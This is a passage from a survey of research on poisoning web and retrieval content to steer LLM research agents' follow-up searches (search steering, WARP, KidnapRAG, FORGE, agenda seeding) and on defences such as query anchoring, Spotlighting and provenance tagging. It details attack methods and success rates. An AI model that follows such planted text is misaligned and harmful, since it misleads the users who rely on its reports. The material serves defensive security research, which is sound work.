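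The experiment used 144 questions about finance and medicine, each requiring three steps. As in the "High Plains" example from the ReAct paper, each page supplied the name that the agent needed for its next search. The agent could only search for a named thing or give a final answer, so its next action showed what it had taken from the page. An attack succeeded if, after reading an edited page, the agent's first departure from the correct route was a search for something else. The success rate covered only questions that the agent had answered correctly, by the correct route, from unedited pages.

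| GPT-5.1 in a ReAct agent | Questions out of 144 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for something off the correct route | 120 | 83.3% | 76–89% |
| Searched for the attacker's chosen decoy | 75 | 52.1% | 44–60% |
| Gave a wrong final answer | 91 | 63.2% | 55–71% |

This is more direct evidence of steering than the other trials provide, because the first two rows count searches instead of final outputs. But the attacker had up to six attempts at each question, changing one thing at a time and watching what the agent searched for next. When Zhou and colleagues reused the finished pages unchanged on 14 other combinations of model and agent, the success rate was between 48% and 68%. That is closer to what an attacker who could not practise on the system could expect.

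The claim that every fact stays true also depends on an automatic check, in which a language-understanding model had to judge that a source passage supports each inserted sentence. At the setting used for the main results, the edited pages preserved 97% of the facts. At the strictest setting they preserved all of them, but the success rate fell to 61.1%, which is the better figure for an attack that keeps every fact true.

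One of their worked examples shows that the boundary is unclear. The question asks which country is home to the stock exchange that lists the insurer AXA, and the original page names both New York and Paris. The edited page opens with a sentence about Paris and adds a word of doubt to the statement about New York. The agent answers France, which counts as wrong, although the original page supports either answer. Such questions seem to be rare, since human reviewers judged the reference answer correct in 97 of 100 sampled items. The added doubt is a broader problem, because casting doubt on a plain fact changes what the reader learns, even if no fact is removed.

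Any change to a page might alter the agent's route, so a comparison with edits of the same size that favoured no candidate would have been useful. The tests of defences provide a rough substitute. Paraphrasing every page, with no attack, reduced the share of correct answers from 100% to 88.9%. Changing the text therefore causes some failures by itself, but far fewer than the attack's edits did.

The inserted sentence contributed the most to the attack's success, which fell by 25 percentage points without it. Changing only the order and tone of existing sentences redirected the next search in 19 of 50 development questions. The attack also succeeded more often when the decoy had the same kind of relationship to the subject as the right answer (95.8%) than when the relationship was distant (68.8%). For instance, an agent asked for a parent company would be easier to steer to another company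 that controls part of the business than to a minor investor.

In the main test, the software always returned the page that the agent asked for. When the researchers used a real embedding retriever that returned three pages per search, the success rate was 75.0%, and the edited pages stayed in the top three 97.1% of the time. However, the retriever searched only the benchmark's own supporting documents, which is much easier than searching the web.

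Zhou and colleagues argue that one wrong turn corrupts everything after it, because the next query starts from the wrong name. To show how the risk grows with the number of steps, they calculate the chance that an attack succeeds at least once:

P(at least one wrong turn) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where pᵢ is the chance of a wrong turn at step i and k is the number of steps. With a 30% chance at each of three steps, the result is about 66%. But this formula assumes that the steps are independent, so it describes repeated opportunities for an error and doesn't show that one error leads to another.

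The experiment provides little evidence about the later steps either. To measure wrong turns, the researchers stopped each run at the first search off the correct route, so the final answers are the only evidence of what happened afterwards. There were 120 wrong searches but 91 wrong answers, so at least 29 of the misdirected runs, about a quarter, still ended with the right answer. Zhou and colleagues don't report which later searches led those runs to it.

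## What has been observed on the open web and in commercial products

In all the trials so far, the experimenters controlled the agent's search results or the collection it searched. There is less evidence from the live web, and the best of it concerns a different strategy, in which the attacker adds text to a page that many of the agent's queries already return, without trying to change the queries. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) calls this attack WARP and measures how often suitable pages exist.

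### Different wording, the same pages

Zhang and colleagues started from questions such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. Their final set had 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and dating apps. They chose topics where people seek advice from other users and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

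Three open-source research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, wrote their own queries and answered every question using live Google results. The researchers logged the pages retrieved from eight sites where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. They called a page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
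|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share from the eight public sites | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Recurring pages from those sites | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Most questions that returned the same page | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Topics with a recurring page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

With OmniThink, the same YouTube video came up for all 11 wordings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. With STORM, the most frequent page came up for 16 questions. Most topics had only 11 questions, so that page must belong to a topic with 22 or 33, and it came up for between about half and three-quarters of that topic's questions.

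STORM found 48 recurring pages on cancelling Xfinity, partly because this was the largest topic, with 33 questions, and a page had to appear for only two of them to count as recurring. But STORM found only one recurring page on weight-loss supplements, which had 22 questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those results.

Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the pages from the eight sites. The paper also presents Wikipedia as a typical target, but Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied only 6% to 9%, so the evidence mainly concerns Reddit, YouTube and Facebook.

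Of the 54 pages that recurred with Co-STORM, 37 also recurred with STORM, so an attacker could study one agent to reach another. However, both agents used the same search service, and a product with its own index might return different pages.

### Adding thirteen words to a page

For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues picked the public page that the agent had retrieved most often and simulated an edit to it, leaving the live page unchanged. Their software sat between the agent and the search service. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or company to the short extract shown with that result.

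| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat the figure, but that range matches the bottom row of the table. Reports cited the page in 34% to 61% of all runs and named the product in 22% to 37%.

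The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose each target from the agent's own earlier searches on the same questions, whereas a real attacker might have only an ordinary search engine. Also, someone who posts a comment doesn't choose which words from the thread appear in a search engine's extract. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, and the researchers altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the product.

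The GEO trials by Luo and colleagues showed that a report can name a product without recommending it. Zhang and colleagues didn't score which product came first, although in one report they print, Co-STORM described an invented dating app as the top choice. How often reports named an invented product also depended on the subject. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, reports named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

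The 176 questions are mostly rewordings of a few originals, so they show that rewording a question doesn't protect an agent. They are weaker evidence of what happens when people ask different things. A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more useful for that. The researchers adapted 460 questions about supplements from Reddit posts and ran them through Co-STORM, which retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and named the invented compound in 10% of its reports.

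### Two opposite bets on the agent's queries

Unlike search steering, which uses one page to send an agent's queries somewhere new, WARP relies on those queries all leading to the same place. The agent doesn't have to follow any suggestion in the edited thread. Returning to the root question would break a trail like KidnapRAG's, but an agent that does so is likely to find the edited thread again. *InceptionRAG* (2026) has a similar aim but plants new documents instead of editing existing ones, and these still ranked when the researchers reworded each query in five ways.

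WARP's planted words have to compete with the rest of the page and the other search results, whereas pages about an invented name face almost no competition. WARP also needs a page that the attacker can edit and that already ranks highly in search engines, and some topics have no such page.

An attacker could combine the two. In the invented example earlier, steering failed completely when ordinary queries returned no planted page. A popular thread that mentions the attacker's term would remove that obstacle. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether agents retrieved, cited and mentioned the planted text, but these measures don't show whether it changed any later query.

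### What commercial products reveal

Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions. They couldn't intercept the companies' searches, and they considered it unethical to plant text on the live web, so they could only examine the citations in the finished reports.

Gemini's reports contained 5,157 citations, 623 of them (12.1%) to the eight public sites. One YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared in the reports on 19 questions. OpenAI's reports contained 748 citations, three of them to those sites. OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them, so the low count doesn't prove that it avoids them. The models were o4-mini-deep-research and a Gemini preview from December 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

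An attacker can use citations to identify existing pages worth editing. In examples that Choi and colleagues print, some commercial services also show intermediate reasoning and search queries, which a KidnapRAG attacker uses to write the bait.

The display also gives the attacker feedback. After publishing a page, the attacker can ask the question again and check whether the agent retrieved the page and whether its next query changed. Practising this way probably helps a great deal, since the pages that Zhou and colleagues edited succeeded more often on the system they had practised on than on others.

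Hiding the queries would make this harder, but KidnapRAG kept about two-thirds of its success when Choi and colleagues hid them. A company can't easily hide the citations because readers need them to check the report.

### Planted text in the news

People are already writing posts for AI systems to find. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported in June that companies selling peptides had been spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, relays the moderators' description of the method. Someone posts a broad question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation, and other accounts work brand names into the discussion. Some of the accounts have long, ordinary-looking histories, and some belong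 to real people the companies pay. In response, the moderators banned separate posts about peptides and hormone therapy and moved the subject into weekly threads.

Zhang and colleagues simulated something close to this, and it was the reason they ran their supplement experiment. The moderators can see the posts and infer their purpose, but not whether the posts changed any AI answer.

None of these reports describes planted text that redirected a deployed agent's searches. A few news stories can't rule it out, though, and a case would be hard for a reporter to find. A moderator sees spam in a thread, the user sees nothing unusual in the agent's report, and only the company that runs the agent has the full record of queries.

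People also plant instructions aimed at AI systems on web pages. Luo and colleagues cite a large-scale measurement by Khodayari and colleagues, who found that most such prompt injection on real pages is invisible to human readers. This finding does not establish that agents obey the instructions or change their searches because of them.

### How few studies test this

Luo and colleagues looked for security studies of AI systems that search the web, published between January 2023 and September 2026, and found 34 that met their criteria. Only nine (26.5%) involve the planning stage, in which the agent decides what to search for, while 19 involve the weighing of evidence, 17 involve retrieval and 17 involve report writing. One study can count towards several stages.

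Even among the nine, several concern problems other than steering, such as users who want a harmful report or queries that leak private information. Luo and colleagues place only FORGE and KidnapRAG in the class of attacks where early documents steer later queries. They classify both as tests on offline or simulated material, although FORGE's network setting mixed planted articles with real search results.

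None of the 34 studies poisoned a commercial deep research product and traced the effect through to the finished report. Four studies of deep research systems used the live web, but they examined jailbreaks, safety filters, invented references and leaks through network traffic. Researchers have shown that planted content can change the output of simpler products. Nestaas and colleagues, for example, changed the recommendations of AI search systems by placing instructions on web pages.

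The closest case to steering is an earlier study, not among the 34, in which researchers used forum posts to lead commercial agents to malicious websites. Following a link differs from writing a new query, but the study shows that one planted page can lead a commercial agent to another.

### What sandboxes leave out

Because there are no live tests, the success rates come from settings that omit much of what happens between a page being published and an agent reading it. Some of these omissions raise the rates and others lower them.

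| Missing from most sandboxes | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Indexing delay, the time a search engine takes to find a new or changed page | Too high |
| Domain reputation, which favours established sites | Too high for new sites, but about right for edits to established pages |
| Spam filtering and moderation | Too high |
| Freshness, as results change and old pages drop out | Could be either |
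| Attackers with time, money and many accounts | Too low |

Incomplete indexing should hinder a trail of pages more than a single edit. A KidnapRAG trail with three links needs five pages: the bait, the links and the final page. If each had an 80% chance of being in the index when the user asks, and the chances were independent, all five would be there only 33% of the time. Pages on one site are probably indexed or missed together, which would raise that figure. The edit that Zhang and colleagues simulated needs only one page that is already in the index, although the search engine still has to pick up the change.

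A site's reputation matters most for the first planted page, which has to compete with genuine pages. It matters much less for pages about an invented name, unless the search engine ignores disreputable sites altogether.

WARP's retrieval rates include Google's ranking of real pages, so they avoid some of these problems. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive. Reddit has reasons to remove such comments. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), company executives and outside studies describe the site as one of the sources that AI chatbots cite most. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) credits Reddit's AI tools with cutting users' exposure to spam by 20% and removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day. After a 20% cut, users would still see most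 of the spam, and other sites may do worse. Zhang and colleagues mention one Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

The effect of a page's age is harder to judge. Search engines may demote older pages, which would help a newly planted page at first and hurt it later. If a steering attack targets a question that few people ask, months might pass before a user asks it, and by then the agent's queries and the competing pages could both have changed.

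Sandbox attackers also work within tight limits. Luo and colleagues allowed them three pages, and Zhang and colleagues put the planted text at the end of each thread, where an agent is least likely to read it. A company with paid accounts could push a comment to the top with votes, post again whenever moderators delete it, and keep using whatever works.

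## Tests of defences that act on the follow-up query

If planted pages cause harm by changing what an agent searches for next, protecting the next query should reduce that harm. Researchers have tested this against FORGE, KidnapRAG and agenda seeding. A defence trial is a rougher test of the mechanism than swapping research plans, because a defence can lower an attack's success rate for reasons unrelated to steering. If a defence fails, the attack may have another route into the report.

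### Putting the user's question back

Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, addresses a flaw in gpt-researcher, whose recursive code drops the root question after the first level. The defence saves the root question at the start and puts it back into the prompt when the model turns retrieved documents into subtasks, and again when it condenses what it has read and proposes questions for the next round. The model is instructed to propose questions that serve the root question as well as the current subtask, and to cover several angles on the topic, including time, place, causes and contrasts. The defence does not stop planted articles from reaching the model.

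The test used ten questions, two from each category, with five planted articles in the network setting. Pan and colleagues ran three older defences for comparison.

| Defence | What it does | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 38.5% | 0.50 |
| Perplexity filtering | Removes text that a language model finds surprising | 29.3% | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the query | 24.6% | 0.49 |
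| Retrieving more documents | Returns 20 documents, which dilutes the planted ones | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Root Query Anchoring | Puts the user's question back into the prompt | 18.3% | 0.62 |

Anchoring cut the full attack's score by more than half, to slightly below 20.6%. Articles without step-by-step arguments or a chain of citations had scored 20.6% with no defence.

It is less clear that anchoring works better than the other defences. Retrieving 20 documents, which doesn't change the planner's prompt, removed 14.6 points, while anchoring removed 20.2. If scores on gpt-researcher vary as much as they did on DeerFlow, an average over ten questions has a standard error of about 5.4 points, roughly the gap between these two defences. So the trial is decent evidence that anchoring helps, but weak evidence that the planning step is the best place to defend.

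The quality score, RACE, comes from the benchmark DeepResearch Bench and rates a report against a reference. The undefended reports scored exactly 0.5000, so they may have been the reference. All the scores come from attacked runs, so the anchored reports might have been better only because they contained less planted material. But the other three defences removed 9 to 15 points of contamination and hardly changed the quality score. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to the reports staying closer to the user's question. The request for several angles may also have helped, and it could lower PRISM by prompting searches that turn up contrary evidence, but the trial didn't test the two parts of the prompt separately.

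The mechanism is clearest in the question about commercial nuclear fusion. With anchoring, the share of retrieved documents that were planted fell from 86% to 38%, and the share of subtasks that matched the attacker's narrative fell from 77% to 32%. PRISM fell from 48.5% to 26.8%. Anchoring doesn't filter documents, so unless the difference between the two runs was due to chance, fewer planted articles came back because the agent searched for different things, as steering predicts. About a third of the subtasks still matched the narrative even with the user's question in the prompt, perhaps because sonofusion is relevant to the question.

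Pan and colleagues repeated the test on two other open-source programs with the same ten questions. On Perplexica, average PRISM fell from 7.5% to 4.0%, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 4.6 points. On DeerFlow, it fell from 15.9% to 6.6%, with standard deviations of 17.0 and 11.1 points. These relative reductions of 47% and 58% are close to the 52% reduction on gpt-researcher.

These spreads are so large that, if the defended and undefended runs were independent, each drop would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. Comparing the runs question by question would be more sensitive, but the published averages don't allow it. Perplexica also filters its results more aggressively, so on some questions few or no planted articles reached the model and there was little to defend against. Neither replication is convincing alone, but the fall in score on all three programs is some evidence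 that the defence works.

### Reminders and filters against a trail of orders

Anchoring assumes that a model will stick to the root question if that question is in its context. A ReAct agent has the question in its context in every round, but KidnapRAG often succeeded anyway. If anchoring works, it must be because the prompt tells the model to use the root question when it writes the next query.

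Choi and colleagues tested three defences, applying each at every step of the agent's search. Sandwich repeats the user's task after the retrieved text, which makes it the closest of the three to anchoring. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. RAGDefender tries to remove planted documents from the retrieved set before the model reads it. The table gives KidnapRAG's success rate on 100 questions from each set.

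| Model | Question set | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ReAct) | HotpotQA | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| | MuSiQue | 66% | 36% | 43% | 74% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 33% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (ReAct) | HotpotQA | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| | MuSiQue | 78% | 84% | 13% | 74% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 62% | 73% | 14% | 1% |
| QwQ-32B (WebThinker) | HotpotQA | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
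| | MuSiQue | 57% | 37% | 26% | 0% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (WebThinker) | HotpotQA | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |
| | MuSiQue | 53% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 15% | 27% | 3% |

Only Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate for all twelve combinations of model and question set, from 53% to 25% on average. Sandwich cut the rate by roughly 40% to 50% on three of the models, but on Llama the rate rose slightly for every question set. RAGDefender nearly stopped the attack on DeepSeek, but on Qwen2.5 the rate rose for every set. Each of these six increases is between 2 and 11 percentage points, which could be noise with 100 questions, though it would be odd for noise to raise the rate on all three sets for both models. At the very least, Sandwich did not protect Llama, and RAGDefender did not protect Qwen2.5.

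A defence can also lower the attack success rate without getting the agent to answer the user's question correctly. With Spotlighting on HotpotQA, Llama mostly stopped obeying the order at the end of the trail, and its rate of giving the attacker's phrase fell from 64% to 22%. But only 11% of its responses contained the correct answer, compared with 75% when there was no attack, so at least two-thirds contained neither. Spotlighting itself didn't cause this drop in correct answers, because Llama still answered 64% of the questions correctly when Choi and colleagues tested Spotlighting against a single planted order.

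QwQ recovered much better. On the same question set, it answered 35% correctly under attack with no defence, 57% with either Sandwich or Spotlighting, and 67% with RAGDefender, which is close to the 71% it reached without an attack. A defence that stops the attacker's answer may therefore still fail to stop the detour, and the attack success rate doesn't show whether it did.

Choi and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation service on the agents' reasoning up to the point where the agent retrieved the page with the attacker's order. In the ReAct agent, the service flagged at least 76% of the sessions under every rival attack and none under KidnapRAG. With QwQ in WebThinker, it flagged 3% to 6% of KidnapRAG sessions. Moderation tools look for harmful content, and searches for a made-up person's quotation contain very little.

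### A false criterion that is on topic

Luo and colleagues based their version of anchoring on FORGE's, but theirs checks each follow-up query after the model has written it instead of changing the prompt. It compares the query's embedding with that of the root question and drops the query if the similarity is too low. They set the threshold so that 90% of the follow-up queries from unattacked runs would pass.

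Against agenda seeding, the check reduced the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%. The attacker's product was the top pick in 20.0% of runs both with and without the check.

This is partly because pages about the measure often came up in the first round of searching, before there was any follow-up query to check. Searches for the measure also look much like ordinary ones. Their median similarity to the root question was 0.42, against 0.60 for follow-up queries in unattacked runs, but the two ranges overlap heavily. The threshold dropped 39.2% of the searches for the measure and 9.1% of the normal queries. Agents wrote 240 searches for the measure in 160 runs, so a run that lost one often had another that passed. A stricter threshold would have dropped many of the queries that an honest investigation needs.

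Luo and colleagues didn't test the prompt-based version from FORGE. It might do better, because a language model can judge relevance more finely than a similarity score can, but there is good reason to doubt that it would help much. In the portable power station example, a planner reminded of the user's question would still have reason to look up the invented index. The query names the right kind of product, and the answer would help the user choose if the index were real. An on-topic check compares the query with the question, and the false claim that the index matters appears in neither.

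How well anchoring works probably depends on how far the planted search strays from the question. A search for an imaginary person's quotation has nothing to do with a question about orchids, so even a crude check ought to catch it, although Choi and colleagues didn't try one. The sonofusion searches are closer to their question, and anchoring removed more than half of those subtasks. The invented index fits its question almost perfectly. This limits the defence's usefulness, because the searches it catches most easily are also the ones that a person reading the query log would notice.

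Apart from the dropped queries, a stricter check could stop the agent from researching useful criteria that the user didn't know about. For example, a buyer who has never heard of a battery's cycle life, the number of charges it can take before it wears out, would want an agent that reads about it to look it up. To the agent, that search looks the same as the search for the invented index, because in both cases a page presents an unfamiliar criterion as important.

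### Checking the evidence instead

Luo and colleagues tested three other defences that leave the query unchanged and act on the pages or on how the agent uses them. The table pools results from Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the dense and sparse versions of the sandbox, with 160 runs in each cell.

| Defence | Correct pick, no attack | Correct pick, agenda seeding | Attacker's pick, agenda seeding | Tokens per unattacked run |
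|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% | 17,600 |
| Anchoring by similarity | 100% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% | 10,500 |

Injection detection uses a language model to judge whether each new page tries to command an AI, and discards the pages that do. When the planted pages contained an injected sentence, the attacker's product was first or second in 11 runs without detection and in none with it. The detector removed no honest pages. It also flagged none of the agenda seeding pages, because they contain no commands, so the results for those pages were identical to those with no defence. Detection raised the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that providers bill for, by about 69%.

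Verification prompting tells the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust measures that only a few sources or promotional ones report, and rely on claims that several independent sources support. It weakened the attack far more than any other defence tested. Kimi-K3, which had chosen the attacker's product in 6 of 20 runs, never chose it with this prompt. But the prompt also made the agent less useful. With the prompt and no attack, the agent chose the correct product in only 86.2% of runs, and DeepSeek did so in only 76.2%.

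Most of these recommendations were lost because the agent declined to name a top pick, which happened in 12.5% of the unattacked runs and 22.5% of the attacked ones. Even under attack, the agent chose the correct product as its top pick less often with the defence than without it. So the lower success rate mostly means that the agent made fewer recommendations, which some users might accept for a medical question but probably not for a choice between vacuum cleaners. Luo and colleagues compare this with a finding from *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* that defensive prompts made agents check more but rarely led them to correct a claim they had already accepted.

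Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed themselves, is the defence most closely tied to steering because it records where the idea for a search came from. It looks for a named concept in each follow-up query, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase, and tags the query if only one website among the pages read so far has mentioned that concept. The agent may still run the search, but the pages it finds carry a label during note-taking and writing. The agent must not let criteria supported only by labelled pages decide the conclusion. Pages found by searching for a term will all mention it, so they aren't independent evidence that the term is important.

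The tagging did not measurably harm unattacked runs. Under agenda seeding, it prevented eight of the 32 successful attacks and caused no new ones (p = 0.008). The share of runs that searched for the measure hardly changed, from 75.6% to 74.4%, so the improvement came from discounting what those searches found. This is evidence that some of the successful attacks depended on follow-up searches. The effect is small partly because only 21.2% of the attacked runs met the condition for a tag. Attackers who adapted to the defence weakened it further.

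### Writing every query in advance

A more drastic defence is to stop retrieved text from influencing the queries at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan-then-execute pattern, in which the agent lists all its tool calls before reading any untrusted text and then carries them out. A planted instruction can't make the agent use a tool that isn't on the list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, recommends checking the plan against security rules before running any of it, then keeping it fixed.

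For a research agent, the tool calls are searches. If the list consists of finished queries, no page can change them, so the agent won't follow a trail of suggested searches or search for an invented measure. A program like gpt-researcher would also have to plan without the preliminary search that Pan and colleagues describe, because planted articles can influence the plan through that search.

The drawback is that the agent can't look up anything it learns about while researching. In the ReAct example about the Colorado orogeny, no one could have written the query "High Plains" before reading the article that mentions it. Every MuSiQue question also requires a query that no one could write before reading an earlier passage. The defence would not limit the many sessions in which an agent makes only one query.

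Fixed queries also bring back an older problem, which is that attackers can write pages to match those queries. An agent that can't search again has no way to recover from a bad result, and PoisonedRAG was much more effective against systems with a single search than against a ReAct agent. Agenda seeding also worked in some of the runs with only one round of searching, where there was no follow-up search to steer.

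A compromise is to fix the steps of the plan but leave blanks for names. For the Colorado question, the plan might be to find the area that the eastern sector extends into, then search for that area's elevation range. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to planned calls, so an attacker could put the wrong place into the blank. But the second search would still be for an elevation range, and the plan would not allow five searches about somebody else.

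This would offer little protection against the edited pages that Zhou and colleagues tested, which led an agent from one blood thinner to another, because a wrong name of the right kind fits the blank. Decoys of that kind worked best in their trial.

A plan with blanks also works only if the question already implies the steps. Someone who asks which power station to buy hasn't said which criteria the agent should look up, and may be asking partly to learn them. Luo and colleagues argue that fixing the plan in advance can protect an agent's actions outside its research, such as sending a report or writing to a file, but not the direction of the research, because the agent's value lies in changing its plan based on what it reads.
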